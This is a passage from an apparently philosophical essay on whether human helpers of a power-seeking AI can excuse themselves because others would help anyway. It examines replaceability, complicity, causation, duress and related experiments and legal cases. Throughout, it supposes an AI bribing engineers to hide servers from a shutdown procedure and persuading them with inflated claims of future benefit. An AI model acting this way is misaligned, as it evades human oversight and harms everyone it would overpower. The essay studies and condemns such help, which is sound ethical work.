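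This gives E a reason to vote no that Parfit's revised view does not, but its weight is unclear. The people the AI harms are no better off if its victory was less secure. If the extra security makes victory more likely, the expected-value calculation already counts it. If it doesn't, someone concerned only with the victims might not see why it matters. Gunnemyr's account also requires a relevant possibility that the harm will not happen. The engineer will insist that there is no such possibility, so even on this account he has to defend his certainty.

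### Chances too small to count

He may concede a chance but say that it is too small for a sensible person to consider. People do ignore tiny risks when they cross a road. Parfit agrees that it may be irrational to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but says this isn't true of a nuclear engineer with the same chance of killing a million people.

Parfit adds that small risks build up when people take them often. Suppose there are 100 reactors, each with 1,000 parts, and each part has a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe. Designers who ignored every such risk could expect a catastrophe about every ten days. The same problem arises if many people adopt the excuse, because each can be right that his own contribution is tiny while together they steadily raise the AI's chance of winning.

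A cut-off also gives odd results when someone can divide an act into parts. Suppose leaving 1,000 servers out of the shutdown procedure adds one in a million to the AI's chance of winning, and the engineer ignores any smaller amount. He could leave the servers out one at a time, adding about one in a billion with each, and ignore every addition.

But a person who never ignores a chance, however small, is open to exploitation. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger demands a man's wallet and threatens to use magic powers to torture a vast number of people if the man refuses. The man is almost sure the stranger is lying, but the stranger can name any number of victims. If that number grows faster than the man's belief in the threat shrinks, the expected harm of refusing will eventually exceed the value of the wallet.

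An AI might try to persuade a public-spirited engineer to help it by telling him that its victory would lead to a trillion trillion happy lives, so even a one-in-a-trillion chance that it was telling the truth would outweigh everyone now alive.

His reasons for refusing don't depend on such numbers. If he counts only the eight billion people alive, a chance below one in eight billion is worth less than one life, and he needs no special rule to ignore it. He can also base his estimate on things he can investigate, such as how many servers he controls and how many other people have access, whereas the only evidence for the trillion trillion lives is the AI's claim. If he counts everyone who might ever live, the stakes have no obvious limit and the problem returns. He must then either accept a cut-off, with the problems it causes in the reactor and server cases, or find some other way to resist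 anyone who can name a large enough number.

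## The claim that someone else would do it anyway

The engineer may give up the claim that his help is too small to matter. He controls a large group of servers, and the AI might well lose without them. But a colleague has the same access and says he will take the offer if the engineer turns it down. The AI would get the servers either way, so the engineer thinks he may as well have the reward.

Whether a person can be replaced does not depend on how much they do. A pilot who bombs a city does something enormous, yet refusing would not have saved anyone if another pilot was ready to fly the same mission. Keeping one old cooling pump running is a small contribution, but the technician who does it is hard to replace if nobody else understands the pump. Venkatesh argues that even if no act is too small to make an expected difference, some acts make none because a similar act would have taken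 their place.

Norcross's argument about chickens does not refute this version of the excuse, because if another customer buys every chicken that someone gives up, sales never fall enough to change production.

### The gap between a helper and his substitute

MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, gives an example of how to measure what a replaceable person adds. Sophie could work for a charity and save ten lives a week. If she turned the job down, the charity would hire someone slightly less efficient, who would save nine. By taking the job, she saves one extra life a week.

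The same subtraction works for harm. Let *e* be the amount by which the engineer's help raises the AI's chance of winning, compared with nobody doing the job. Let *s* be the corresponding figure for his substitute, and *a* the chance that the substitute does it. The engineer's marginal contribution is then

*m* = *e* − *as*

Suppose *e* is two percentage points and the AI's victory would harm all eight billion people alive.

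| Substitute | *a* | *s* | *m* | Expected number harmed by the engineer's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | – | 2 points | 160 million |
| Less able, and may refuse | 80% | 1.5 points | 0.8 points | 64 million |
| Slightly less able, but certain to accept | 100% | 1.9 points | 0.1 points | 8 million |
| Equally able and certain to accept | 100% | 2 points | 0 | 0 |
| Keener and certain to accept | 100% | 2.5 points | −0.5 points | 40 million fewer |

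A substitute might do less for the AI because he knows the shutdown procedure less well and can hide fewer servers. He might also need a week to get access, and the authorities could cut the power before then. A more eager substitute might volunteer help that the engineer would never have given, which would make *m* negative.

On the earlier figures, a self-interested engineer would take the $1 million even if nobody could replace him, so his decision doesn't depend on whether a colleague would do the job instead. A public-spirited engineer would take it only if he were almost certain that the colleague would otherwise do the job. If the colleague is equally able, the expected harm exceeds the reward unless the chance that the colleague fails to do the job is below 1 in 1.6 billion.

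### Whether the substitute exists

People who say that "someone else" would do it often have nobody in mind. The engineer should be able to name at least one other person with the right access.

He should then ask whether that person would really agree. The colleague may be boasting, or may expect to refuse when the moment comes. If the engineer knows about the colleague only from the AI, he has even less evidence.

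Each time the AI approaches someone new, it also risks being reported. Suppose it can keep asking people for as long as it likes. Each person has a 50% chance of accepting, a 40% chance of refusing quietly and a 10% chance of reporting the offer, and one report is enough to stop the plan. Acceptances are five times as likely as reports, so the AI has a 5 in 6 chance of finding a helper before someone reports it. The engineer's quiet refusal therefore has a 1 in 6 chance of stopping the plan, even though the AI can always ask someone else, and if he reports the offer himself, he stops it at once.

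A substitute may also leave his previous work undone. Suppose the AI has three helpers, whose jobs raise its chance of winning by five, three and one percentage points. If the person in the most important job refuses and the other two are equally able, the AI can move them up and leave the least important job empty. His refusal then lowers the AI's chance of winning by one point instead of five. It has no effect only if a fourth willing person was idle. MacAskill mentions that replacement can be considerably more complicated than in Sophie's case, but does not work through the complications.

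The substitute could be an AI that learns to do the job. If an AI could take over a helper's job next month, the helper gives the stronger side a month's head start, which may or may not matter in a conflict.

### When every candidate points to the next

Suppose ten engineers have the same access, and the AI offers to pay them for help, one at a time, until one accepts. Each would refuse if he knew his refusal would stop the AI, but would accept if he expected a later engineer to do so.

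The tenth engineer can't claim that someone else would help if he refused, so he refuses. The ninth can predict this, so he knows that his own choice is decisive too, and he also refuses. The same reasoning applies to the eighth and so on back to the first. If they all know this about one another, none of them helps the AI.

The excuse therefore requires at least one person who would accept even if he knew he was decisive. One such person at the end of the line makes it true for the nine before him, and the first engineer takes the money. If each of the others has an independent 5% chance of being such a person, the first engineer should think there is a 37% chance that at least one of them is. He can't raise this figure by counting people who would accept only because they believed the excuse, unless he has some other reason to think the excuse is true.

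If the first engineer accepts, the AI never asks the other nine, so he can go on believing they would have said yes and nobody will find out whether he was right.

*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) calls a situation an "each/we dilemma" when each person acts rightly but the group produces a bad result. The ten engineers avoid this dilemma as long as they know one another's intentions. The dilemma returns if the line of engineers has no known end, or if the AI convinces each of them that someone further along has no scruples.

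### Pre-emption

Suppose that Y, one of Parfit's two gunmen, is ready to shoot a man but will do so only if X does not. X shoots, and the man dies. Philosophers call this pre-emption, meaning that one act causes a harm that another would otherwise have caused.

Y would have killed the man if X had not, but X still killed him. Judging causation only by whether the harm would have happened anyway gives the odd result that nobody caused the death, since Y never fired. Likewise, if the engineer leaves the servers running and the AI uses them to win, he has helped cause its victory, even if his colleague would have done the same.

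Someone can therefore cause a harm without affecting whether it happens, and moral theories disagree about which of the two matters. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* describes a group of young men who come across an old man alone, one of whom is determined to rob him. If another robs him first, the essay argues, it would be absurd to call that robber blameless, and consequentialists must agree because they call an act wrong if it has bad consequences. But most consequentialists compare an act with what would have happened otherwise. If the old man would have lost the same money in the same way, they have to find some other fault in the robbery, such as its effect on the robber's later behaviour.

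### George the chemist

The best-known case of a replaceable person with scruples comes from *Against Utilitarianism*, in which the English philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, an unemployed chemist with small children. His wife has to work, and the strain is damaging the family. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he opposes chemical warfare. The colleague replies that refusing won't make the laboratory go away, and that the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research more zealously.

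If George takes the job, his contribution is negative, as in the last row of the table, because the weapons would develop more slowly. His family would also gain. FIU's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams' "Against Utilitarianism"* quotes Williams's view that utilitarianism tells George to take the job.

According to Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), Williams objected that utilitarianism makes people responsible for too much, including what other people do. If George refuses and the keener chemist speeds up the research, a utilitarian counts the extra weapons against George. Williams's more important objection was that a person can't think like this and keep his integrity. George's opposition to chemical weapons is one of the commitments that make him who he is, but a utilitarian treats it as one more preference to weigh against the rest.

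A critic can reply that the victims of the weapons would trade George's integrity for a slower programme. Williams did not think such trades were always wrong. In his companion case, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen prisoners by shooting one. If he refuses, a man called Pedro will kill all twenty. MacAskill points out that Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right about Jim, and objected only that utilitarians make the answer look too easy.

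George's case gives the engineer very little support. George would do the work less eagerly than his substitute, but the engineer proposes to do exactly what the AI wants. To make *m* negative, the engineer would have to take the job and do it badly. The AI would probably notice, and he would lose the reward that tempted him.

### Replaceability in choosing a career

MacAskill uses replaceability to defend taking a lucrative job in order to donate much of the income. Suppose Sophie could earn $50,000 a year at a charity or $150,000 in a lucrative job. If she took the lucrative job and donated $100,000, she could pay for two charity workers. Someone else would do the charity work if she didn't, but whoever took the lucrative job in her place would probably donate very little. She therefore does more good by taking the lucrative job and donating.

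He extends the argument to jobs that many people consider unethical, such as engineering for a petrochemical company. The obvious objection is that Sophie would do harm by taking such a job, whereas if she refused it, her substitute would do the damage and she would only fail to prevent it. Many people think doing harm is worse than allowing it. A surgeon, for example, may not kill one patient and use her organs to save five others.

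MacAskill replies that Sophie, unlike the surgeon, need not make anyone worse off. Her substitute would cause at least as much pollution, and her donations help people whom his salary would not. MacAskill argues that if the people threatened by climate change understood the facts, they would all ask her to take the job.

This reply does not cover jobs in which a different worker would harm different people. A trader who speculates in wheat makes different trades from her substitute, so she may hurt some people who would otherwise have been safe. For such cases, MacAskill relies on the harm being a side effect that she foresees but doesn't intend, like the civilian deaths when an air force bombs a munitions factory. He accepts that the benefit must be much greater than the harm, since it would not seem right to cause 100 civilian deaths to save 101 other civilians.

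MacAskill grants that Williams may be right about George's integrity, but says that many people have no deep commitment against the careers available to them, and that others have one that rests on a mistake. For example, a campaigner who hates petrochemical companies because they damage the climate has no reason to avoid working for one if the job would let her fund better ways of protecting the climate. Friedrich Engels hated his job at a capitalist firm but kept it to support Karl Marx, which MacAskill thinks showed more integrity than resigning would have.

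His other historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than whoever would have replaced him.

The engineer fails nearly all of MacAskill's conditions. He keeps the reward, so the people he endangers get nothing from it, and he leaves them worse off unless his colleague would certainly have done the same work equally well. MacAskill also excludes what he calls reprehensible careers, such as those of a hit man or a concentration camp guard. Secretly helping an AI to overpower humanity surely belongs with these.

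An engineer who took the AI's money in order to sabotage it would be in Schindler's position and not a defector, but he would have difficulty staying loyal. MacAskill warns that people who take lucrative jobs for good reasons may gradually adopt their colleagues' values. He suggests that they declare their intentions publicly, so that going back on them would be embarrassing, but a secret saboteur can't do that.

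### Experiments on the excuse

Economists have tested whether people act on the excuse when their choices have real victims. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered subjects €10 to let the experimenters kill a healthy mouse. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, reports that 45.9% accepted when they decided alone and 75.9% when they traded in a market. Falk said in *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), a University of Bonn press release, that traders in a large market can use the excuse that someone else will buy or sell if they don't.

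The experiment is weak evidence that this excuse caused the difference. In one version of the market, a single buyer and a single seller bargained over €20, and the mouse died only if they reached a deal. Either could save it by refusing, so neither could say that someone else would make the trade anyway. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, also noticed that the traders had ten rounds to give in, while people deciding alone had one. In their own experiment, taking up to 20 Swiss francs cancelled a 60-franc donation for a leprosy patient's surgery. They varied the number of rounds separately from the type of decision and concluded that repetition, rather than trading, had eroded people's morals.

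Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested the excuse more directly. They put 128 subjects into groups of eight, with eight mice to each group. Every subject who chose to kill got €10, and one such choice was enough to kill all eight mice. In these groups, 58.6% took the money, compared with 46.0% of the 124 subjects who each decided the fate of one mouse. Every group lost all its mice. (Laboratories had bred the mice for research but had no use for them, and would otherwise have gassed them all. Subjects learned this only afterwards.)

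Subjects who thought they were less likely to be decisive were more willing to kill mice. But 17.9% of those who were certain that their refusal would save no mice still refused. The researchers estimated from subjects' choices and beliefs that only 8.9% would have killed eight mice for €10 if each had decided alone.

They repeated the test with a charity for children with cancer. Among subjects who decided alone, 39.7% kept €10 instead of giving the charity €15. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the whole €120 donation, 58.3% kept the money. When subjects unexpectedly had to choose again, the share who kept the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups but hardly changed among those deciding alone.

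Like the voters in Duffy and Tavits's experiment, the subjects greatly overestimated their chance of being decisive, which was actually about 0.2%. Onlookers with nothing to gain made similar estimates, so the subjects had not talked themselves into feeling powerless. As they learned that their chance was smaller than they had thought, more of them used the excuse.

The other members' choices made a refusal useless in these groups, but nobody stepped in when someone refused, so there was no substitute in the strict sense. Another version came closer to the case of the ten engineers, because the eight members chose in turn and could see what earlier members had done. About 32% of those choosing while the donation was intact took the money, compared with about 95% of those choosing after someone had destroyed it. In the first round, 43.3% of first movers took the money, which is not significantly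 different from the figure for people deciding alone. Only two of the seventeen first movers who refused saw the donation survive. When the groups played again, 76.7% of first movers took the money.

In a market experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, five buyers and five sellers traded, and each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. Each further trade was less profitable, and the last ones left the buyer and seller only a few cents to share. In one version, each person could make at most three trades, so holding back prevented some trades. In another, any trader could make all fifteen, so someone else could always take a deal that one trader turned down. With limits, 32% of participants tried to make the least profitable trades, compared with 83% without limits.

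The same thing happened when the researchers filled a market with people whose scruples were close to average, which suggests that the result wasn't due to a few greedy traders taking over. In another test, they told some traders that many people in an earlier session had been active, and told others that few had been. The first group traded more.

Some people may even pay for the excuse. Ziegler and colleagues report that almost a third of participants in Falk and Szech (2016) paid to make it less clear that their own choice decided a morally questionable outcome. Falk and Szech's 2016 paper, *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, has the same title as the later paper on the experiment with groups of eight.

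The excuse has also failed to sway subjects when a social norm condemned the selfish act, according to *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), a working paper by Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir. When there was no such norm, subjects were more inclined to act selfishly if another subject could do so instead. In the published version, *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (2023), Bartling and Özdemir are more cautious and say only that their data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm can limit the excuse's effect.

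A norm against trading was not enough to prevent it in the vaccine market. Participants considered trading about equally inappropriate whether or not others could replace them, but they traded far more when others could. They were competing for small sums over repeated rounds, which may have made the norm easier to ignore. Most people condemn treason, and this might stop some potential defectors from using the excuse. But the engineer may not think of leaving a few servers switched on as treason, and even if he does, he may still take the money when he expects a colleague to take it first.

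### The excuse among AI developers

Politicians and executives used the argument long before AI developers did. In 2002 Tony Blair, then British prime minister, said that if Britain closed its defence industry, someone else would supply the same arms. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia by saying that other Western countries would take Britain's place, with fewer scruples. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide the losses of the American energy company Enron, is quoted by Falk and colleagues as saying that the company would have found another finance chief if he had refused. He did not think this excused him, and compared the argument to excusing a murder because someone else would have committed it.

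Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make current AI systems possible, told the New York Times after leaving Google in 2023 that part of him regretted his life's work. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

Others have made this claim about AI systems that nobody has built yet. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that people could not stop AI's progress but could steer it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argued that if one company did not build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published that same month, says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier, rather than leaving it to developers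 who care less about safety.

The older chemist made this argument to George, but it fits an employee better than a company. George's laboratory has one job to fill, so by taking it he keeps the keener chemist out. Likewise, a careful researcher who joins an AI company may keep out a careless one. But a new AI company does not close down any of its rivals, and the competition may make them work faster. To show that it helps, the company needs evidence that it makes other developers more careful, or that its own systems are safe enough to outweigh any increase in speed.

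"Nearly as fast" also means some delay. A few months might matter little, or might give researchers time to find a serious flaw in a system before anyone relied on it. The companies have an interest in thinking the delay would not matter, just as the engineer has an interest in believing his colleague.

Each company justifies itself by pointing to the others, as the ten engineers do. But the companies can negotiate in public, and governments can impose the same limits on all of them, whereas people who receive secret offers may not know who the other candidates are.

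AI developers also differ from defectors in what they know and intend. A developer usually expects his system to serve people, and he can point to benefits such as new medicines. He may be wrong about the danger, but he isn't knowingly helping an enemy. The defecting engineer believes that the AI is preparing to take power, and he wants to be paid for letting it. A developer would be in the same position if he learned that one of his models was preparing to take power and kept it running because a rival's model would soon do the same.

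## Blame for helping when the help made no difference

Suppose the engineer takes the AI's offer and the AI wins. The survivors later learn that the AI had servers to spare and would have won without his. Nobody needs to estimate his pivot probability any more, because everyone knows he was not pivotal. The survivors may still blame him for the AI's victory, and he will answer that he had no effect on it.

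### Kutz and the Dresden bombers

The philosopher Christopher Kutz (2000), in *Complicitous Accountability*, holds each of the roughly 8,000 airmen who took part in the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945 accountable for the firestorm. Each man's contribution was tiny, and the city would have burned without him, so each could tell a survivor that he had not caused her suffering.

Kutz's complicity principle is meant to answer this defence. It holds that a person who intentionally takes part in a wrong that others do is accountable for what they do together, whatever difference he made himself. The airman's link to the victims is his intention to do his part in the raid.

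Taking part makes a person accountable, but Kutz adds that the right response depends on who is responding and on how each person is related to the wrong, so a victim may be justified in a reaction that an onlooker is not. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, points out that Kutz adds complicity to the ordinary responsibility people have for harm they cause directly. A pivotal engineer would therefore have to answer both for the difference he made and for taking part, while a surplus engineer, whose help the AI did not need, would have to answer only for taking part.

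A person can intend to do his part in a project he dislikes, as a reluctant airman does when he flies the mission. So the engineer could have intended to take part in a conquest even if he only wanted the money and hoped the AI would lose. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, avoids the question of intention by widening Kutz's principle to cover anyone who knowingly participates, whether or not he succeeds in contributing anything. The engineer knows what the servers are for, so the wider principle covers him.

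Kutz's principle works less well when people do harm without a joint project. If hundreds of trawlers empty a fishing ground, the stock might have collapsed even if any one of them had stayed in port, and each crew was fishing only for itself. People naturally blame the crews that took the fish, but that blame is based on what the crews caused rather than on any shared intention. This problem seldom arises with defectors, because each one knowingly joins the AI's plan even if he never hears of the other helpers.

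The claim that the airmen caused nothing is also doubtful, because each crew's bombs affected where and when some of the fires started, even though the city would have burned without them. A small part of a great harm can still be a serious harm. Up to 25,000 people died in Dresden, or about three for each airman, though dividing the deaths this way is open to Parfit's objection to shares.

### Gardner's causal requirement

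Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argues that no one can be complicit in a wrong without contributing causally to it. He begins with Solzhenitsyn's remark that a courageous man may let the lie come into the world, "but not through me", and asks how a wrong could come through a person who had no influence on it. In his view, accomplices influence events through what the main wrongdoer does. A man who hires a hitman contributes to a killing, although the hitman is the killer. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin also require a causal contribution for complicity.

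Gardner thinks a surplus helper is complicit only if his help affected what the wrongdoer did. Suppose someone lends tools to a burglar who could have got in without them. If she uses them to break in, the lender has assisted her. If they have no effect on what she does, he has only tried to assist, which may be wrong but is not complicity. Similarly, the engineer is an accomplice if the AI ran on his servers, even though it had others. If it never used his servers, he only tried to help. Lawson would blame him for the victory in both cases.

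Gardner gives two reasons why help that the wrongdoer used but didn't need should count against the helper. The first is that help often does make the difference, and this risk may justify a general rule against giving it. The second comes from his reply to an arms dealer who says that somebody else would have made the same sales. The dealer wants the competitors' deals he prevented to offset his own. Gardner replies that the dealer has to justify his own deals, and that he can't do so by pointing to the ones he prevented, because he made his deals for profit and not in order to prevent the others.

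The engineer has the same difficulty. He thought about the AI's other servers, but keeping them out of use was not his reason for helping. Oskar Schindler could meet Gardner's condition, since he ran his munitions factories partly to keep out a more efficient manager.

On this argument, the engineer has no justification, but it doesn't follow that his victims were any worse off. Someone who thinks that only effects on victims matter will still see Gardner's two entries as cancelling out.

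### Votes as partial causes

Gardner's argument requires that a person can contribute to an outcome that would have happened anyway. Alvin Goldman and Richard Tuck have argued that this is possible in elections, and *Voting and Causal Responsibility* (Brennan and Sayre-McCord 2014) compares their accounts. Goldman and Tuck both say that a vote can help cause a victory without being necessary for it, provided it belongs to a set of votes that is just large enough to win. Tuck compares this to a case of pre-emption, in which a police officer kills a robber whom a colleague would otherwise have shot.

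Goldman counts any set of votes just large enough to win as a cause of the result. Every vote for the winner belongs to some set like this, so each is a partial cause, even in a landslide. Tuck counts only the set that actually settled the result. If the committee of five votes aloud in alphabetical order and everyone says yes, Goldman treats all five members as causes of the AI's victory. Tuck includes only A, B and C, because the AI already had the three votes it needed when D and E spoke.

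When nobody knows the order of the contributions, Tuck's account gives each person a probability of having been a cause. In an example from Brennan and Sayre-McCord, one candidate gets 6,000 votes and the other 3,999. The winner needed only 4,000, so each of her voters has a two-thirds chance of having been in the set that elected her, though none was pivotal. If an AI needed 20 helpers to win and recruited 40, each helper would have a 50% chance of having been a cause of its victory on Tuck's account and would certainly have been a cause on Goldman's.

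A helper who joins late has a better defence than a late voter. Goldman treats early and late votes alike because elections have a convention of counting all votes equally, regardless of order. Brennan and Sayre-McCord think that without such a convention, earlier acts should count as pre-empting later ones. An AI's recruitment of helpers has no such convention, so the twenty-first helper could argue that the first twenty had already ensured the outcome. But he would have to show that their help was complete and that none of them could have withdrawn.

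Brennan and Sayre-McCord don't think the chance of being a cause is a good guide to action. As in Parfit's first mining case, someone who wanted to be a cause of the largest rescue might join a crew that already had enough people and leave others to die.

They consider a woman who voted for Hitler in July 1932 and says in her defence that her vote almost certainly changed nothing. They doubt that this should move anyone. Jason Brennan, in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *How Could There Even Be an Ethics of Voting?*, finds a similar case puzzling, in which Germans who voted for the Nazis or Nationalists in November 1932 did a lot of harm as a group, but none of them would have changed anything by voting differently.

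Brennan and Sayre-McCord agree with Goldman and Tuck that the whole group of voters was responsible, but they put most emphasis on what the woman would be responsible for even if Hitler had lost. She held odious views, expressed them at the ballot box, and "bent her agency" towards his victory, meaning that she acted to help bring it about. On Goldman's and Tuck's accounts, the supporters of a losing candidate have no outcome to be responsible for, so if the AI lost despite the engineer's help, those accounts would give no grounds for blaming him. Brennan and Sayre-McCord could still blame him for choosing the wrong side and for risking other people's lives.

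The comparison with the voter is imperfect because the engineer doesn't support the AI or express enthusiasm for it. His choice shows that he will work for a side he thinks is wrong if it pays him. He has still put his action at that side's service, but only if his help could have had some effect. Brennan and Sayre-McCord say that voting counts as bending one's agency because its effect on a candidate's chances, however small, is never zero. A person who helped the AI after it had already won could be guilty of cheering it on or profiting from it, but on this view he would not have bent his agency towards its winning.

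### Two people who both fail to act

A person can help the AI by doing nothing, as when a guard leaves an alarm alone. Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, describes a chemical plant that will explode unless two workers press their buttons at the same moment. They are in different rooms and have no time to contact each other. Each decides to keep reading his magazine, and the plant explodes. Each can say that pressing his own button would not have prevented the explosion, because the other man didn't press his.

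In a second version, a machine was supposed to press the other button, but it jammed. Sartorio thinks that the remaining worker is then responsible for not trying to prevent the explosion, but not for the explosion itself. He is like a man who decides not to rescue a drowning child, unaware that sharks would have stopped him from reaching her.

Sartorio argues that neither worker's failure caused the explosion in either version. If useless omissions counted as causes, almost any omission would cause almost anything that followed. Whether a person or a machine controls the other button also makes no difference to what one worker causes. But she finds it unacceptable that, when both workers are at fault, each would escape responsibility because the other also behaved badly, even though the plant exploded only because they both did.

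Her solution is that their joint failure to press both buttons caused the explosion, and each man shares responsibility for that failure. A person can therefore be responsible for an outcome he didn't cause, as long as he is responsible for something that did cause it.

She suggests that this might also apply to elections. Suppose 100 people can vote, and the worse candidate wins by 30 votes to 20 because 50 supporters of the better one stay at home. The lack of eleven more votes for the better candidate caused the result, though no single abstention did. If each abstainer shares responsibility for that lack, each is responsible for the result.

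Now suppose that shutting down the AI takes two engineers, each at a separate switch, and the AI has bribed both. On Sartorio's account, neither can excuse himself by pointing to the other. The first engineer would have a better defence if a mechanical fault had already disabled the second switch. The survivors could then blame him for not trying, but not for the AI's victory.

Parfit denied that it matters morally whether other people or natural causes supply the rest of a harm. Sartorio thinks he may have reached this view because he correctly noticed that this difference doesn't matter to causation. Her own distinction gives no clear answer if the AI itself had jammed the second switch, since that would be neither an ordinary fault nor a human failure.

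### How courts have met the excuse

Criminal courts have to decide such cases even though philosophers disagree about them. *Causation and Repentance*, an article on American law, observes that a court can't convict someone of murder unless his actions caused the death, but that causation is "almost irrelevant" for an accused accomplice. It argues that the law should change.

An American case from the 1890s shows how little an accomplice may need to contribute. According to PastPaperHero's *State ex rel. Martin v. Tally*, a study aid for law students, a man named Ross had a sexual relationship with the sister-in-law of an Alabama judge, John Tally. Her brothers, the Skeltons, threatened to kill him, and when he left for the town of Stevenson they rode after him with guns. A relative of Ross telegraphed a warning to Stevenson. Tally then sent the telegraph operator there a message telling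 him not to let Ross escape. The Skeltons killed Ross.

The Alabama Supreme Court, in *State v. Tally* (1894), found Tally guilty and removed him from office. The case was an impeachment, not a murder trial, but the court had to decide whether he had aided the killing. The brothers might well have killed Ross without the telegram, but the court held that Tally's help counted as aid if it made the killing easier or deprived Ross of a chance of survival that he would otherwise have had, even if nobody could prove that he would have taken it. By the same test, an engineer whose servers made an AI's victory easier would have aided that victory.

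International criminal tribunals have used a somewhat stricter standard for aiding and abetting, which requires the help to have had a "substantial effect" on the crime. Prosecutors don't have to show that the crime would have failed without the help. The test protects people whose help was trivial, such as someone who sold lunch to the AI's technicians, but not people whose only defense is that the AI had other helpers.

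German law requires little for an act to count as aid. Hefendehl's university lecture notes, *Vorlesung Strafrecht Allgemeiner Teil* (2023), define aid, whether physical or psychological, as any act that objectively furthers the offence or makes it easier. In a case about Auschwitz, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that general service in the camp alone could count as helping the leaders of the state and the SS to commit murder (BGH 2016).

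Irmgard Furchner was the only shorthand typist at the headquarters of the Stutthof concentration camp. In December 2022, the regional court in Itzehoe convicted her of aiding 10,505 murders and five attempted murders (LG Itzehoe, 2022). Her appeal failed in August 2024, according to the Federal Court of Justice's *Conviction of a Former Civilian Employee at Stutthof Concentration Camp final* (2024). She was convicted even though the camp could presumably have found another typist.

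Typing letters is an ordinary job, and courts can't treat everyone who does routine work for a criminal as an accomplice. According to Verfassungsblog's *Die Grenzen der „Neutralität“* (2024), the appeal ruling helped clarify the limits of liability for work that looks neutral from outside. The engineer knows why the AI wants one group of servers left off a list, and he is not simply doing his job when he leaves them off, though that one omission may look neutral too.

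### What a small role changes

A small role can reduce a helper's punishment without making him innocent. Under German law, for example, an accessory to murder faces a lower range of sentences than the murderer. Furchner received a two-year suspended sentence, but her case is weak evidence of how much a minor role counts, because she was 18 and 19 at the time of the crimes and the court gave her a juvenile sentence.

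The same distinction applies to moral blame. Gunnemyr and Touborg (2023), in *You Just Didn't Care Enough*, separate what a person is blameworthy for from how blameworthy he is. They argue that the first depends on the quality of his will, which they usually take to mean how much he cares about what he ought to care about. Roughly, he is to blame for an outcome if it is worse than some alternative and came about because he cared too little about what made it worse.

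In their example, Suzy breaks an elderly couple's window to upset them. The husband sees it, has a heart attack and dies. Suzy is to blame for breaking the window and upsetting the couple, because she cared too little about their distress. If she cared as much as she should about whether they lived, she is not to blame for the death, even though she caused it.

The engineer can't use Suzy's defence, because he foresaw the AI's victory. He could say that he did care about its victims and would have refused if that could have saved them. Gunnemyr and Touborg also require the right causal link between his lack of care and the outcome: a genuine process must connect the two, and the lack of care must have made the outcome more secure. Both conditions could be met if the AI ran on the servers he provided, even if it had others, but the first would presumably not be met if the AI never used them.

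How much he cared also affects how much blame he deserves. Three engineers could each leave the same servers running, with the same result. The first has strong evidence that the AI will win anyway and would refuse without that evidence. The second takes the AI's word for it because he wants the money. The third would accept even if he knew that his servers would decide the war. None of them makes a difference, but the third deserves the most blame and the first the least. The excuse can therefore reduce the first engineer's blame, if he really believes it and has good reason to.

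The size of a role matters partly because a senior engineer is likely to know more about the AI's plans than a junior technician and can refuse with less fear of losing his job. But a technician who helps eagerly, knowing exactly what he is helping, may deserve more blame than a manager who signs a form without reading it.

### Duress

A person who acts under duress helps because someone has threatened him. If the AI says it will kill the engineer's children unless he leaves the servers running, he can plead duress even if his help decided the war. His defence is that the AI would have killed his children if he had refused. Unlike the excuse that his help changed nothing, this defence doesn't depend on whether refusing would have affected the war.

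Threats can also give a person a different kind of justification. Gardner describes a captive who, like Williams's traveller Jim, must harm one innocent person to stop his captors from doing the same to a hundred others. Gardner thinks the captive should do it. This defence works only because the captive's choice makes a difference to the hundred, so it is almost the reverse of the engineer's defence.

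Under English law, duress is no defence to murder, even for an accomplice, although a threat may still affect how harshly people judge him.

Losing a reward is not duress, but an AI's offer of protection can look like a threat. Suppose the AI promises to spare the engineer's family if he helps, without saying what will happen to them if he refuses. If refusing would leave them to suffer only what everyone else suffers, the AI has offered him a privilege, and accepting it is closer to taking a bribe. If the AI would punish them in particular for his refusal, it has threatened him. To plead duress, he would have to show that he had good reason to fear that punishment, not just that he wanted his family to fare better than everyone else's.

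## When one person's choice goes together with other people's

When the engineer says the AI would win without him, he imagines his own servers gone and every other helper still in place. That picture can be wrong in two ways.

Choices can go together through influence, as when a colleague sees the engineer refuse and refuses too, or when D always copied E in one version of the committee of five. They can also go together through correlation. Suppose an engineer in another country receives the same offer and thinks about it in the same way, but never hears what the first engineer did. If the two usually decide alike, one refusal is a sign that the other has refused too, although neither caused the other.

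Influence is part of a person's marginal contribution, and everyone agrees that it counts. Correlation adds nothing to that contribution, and philosophers disagree about whether a rational person should consider it.

### A refusal that breaks a chain

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagines 100 people in a square who might start a riot. Each will join once a certain number of others have. Granovetter calls this number the person's threshold, but "joining point" avoids confusion with the number of helpers an AI needs.

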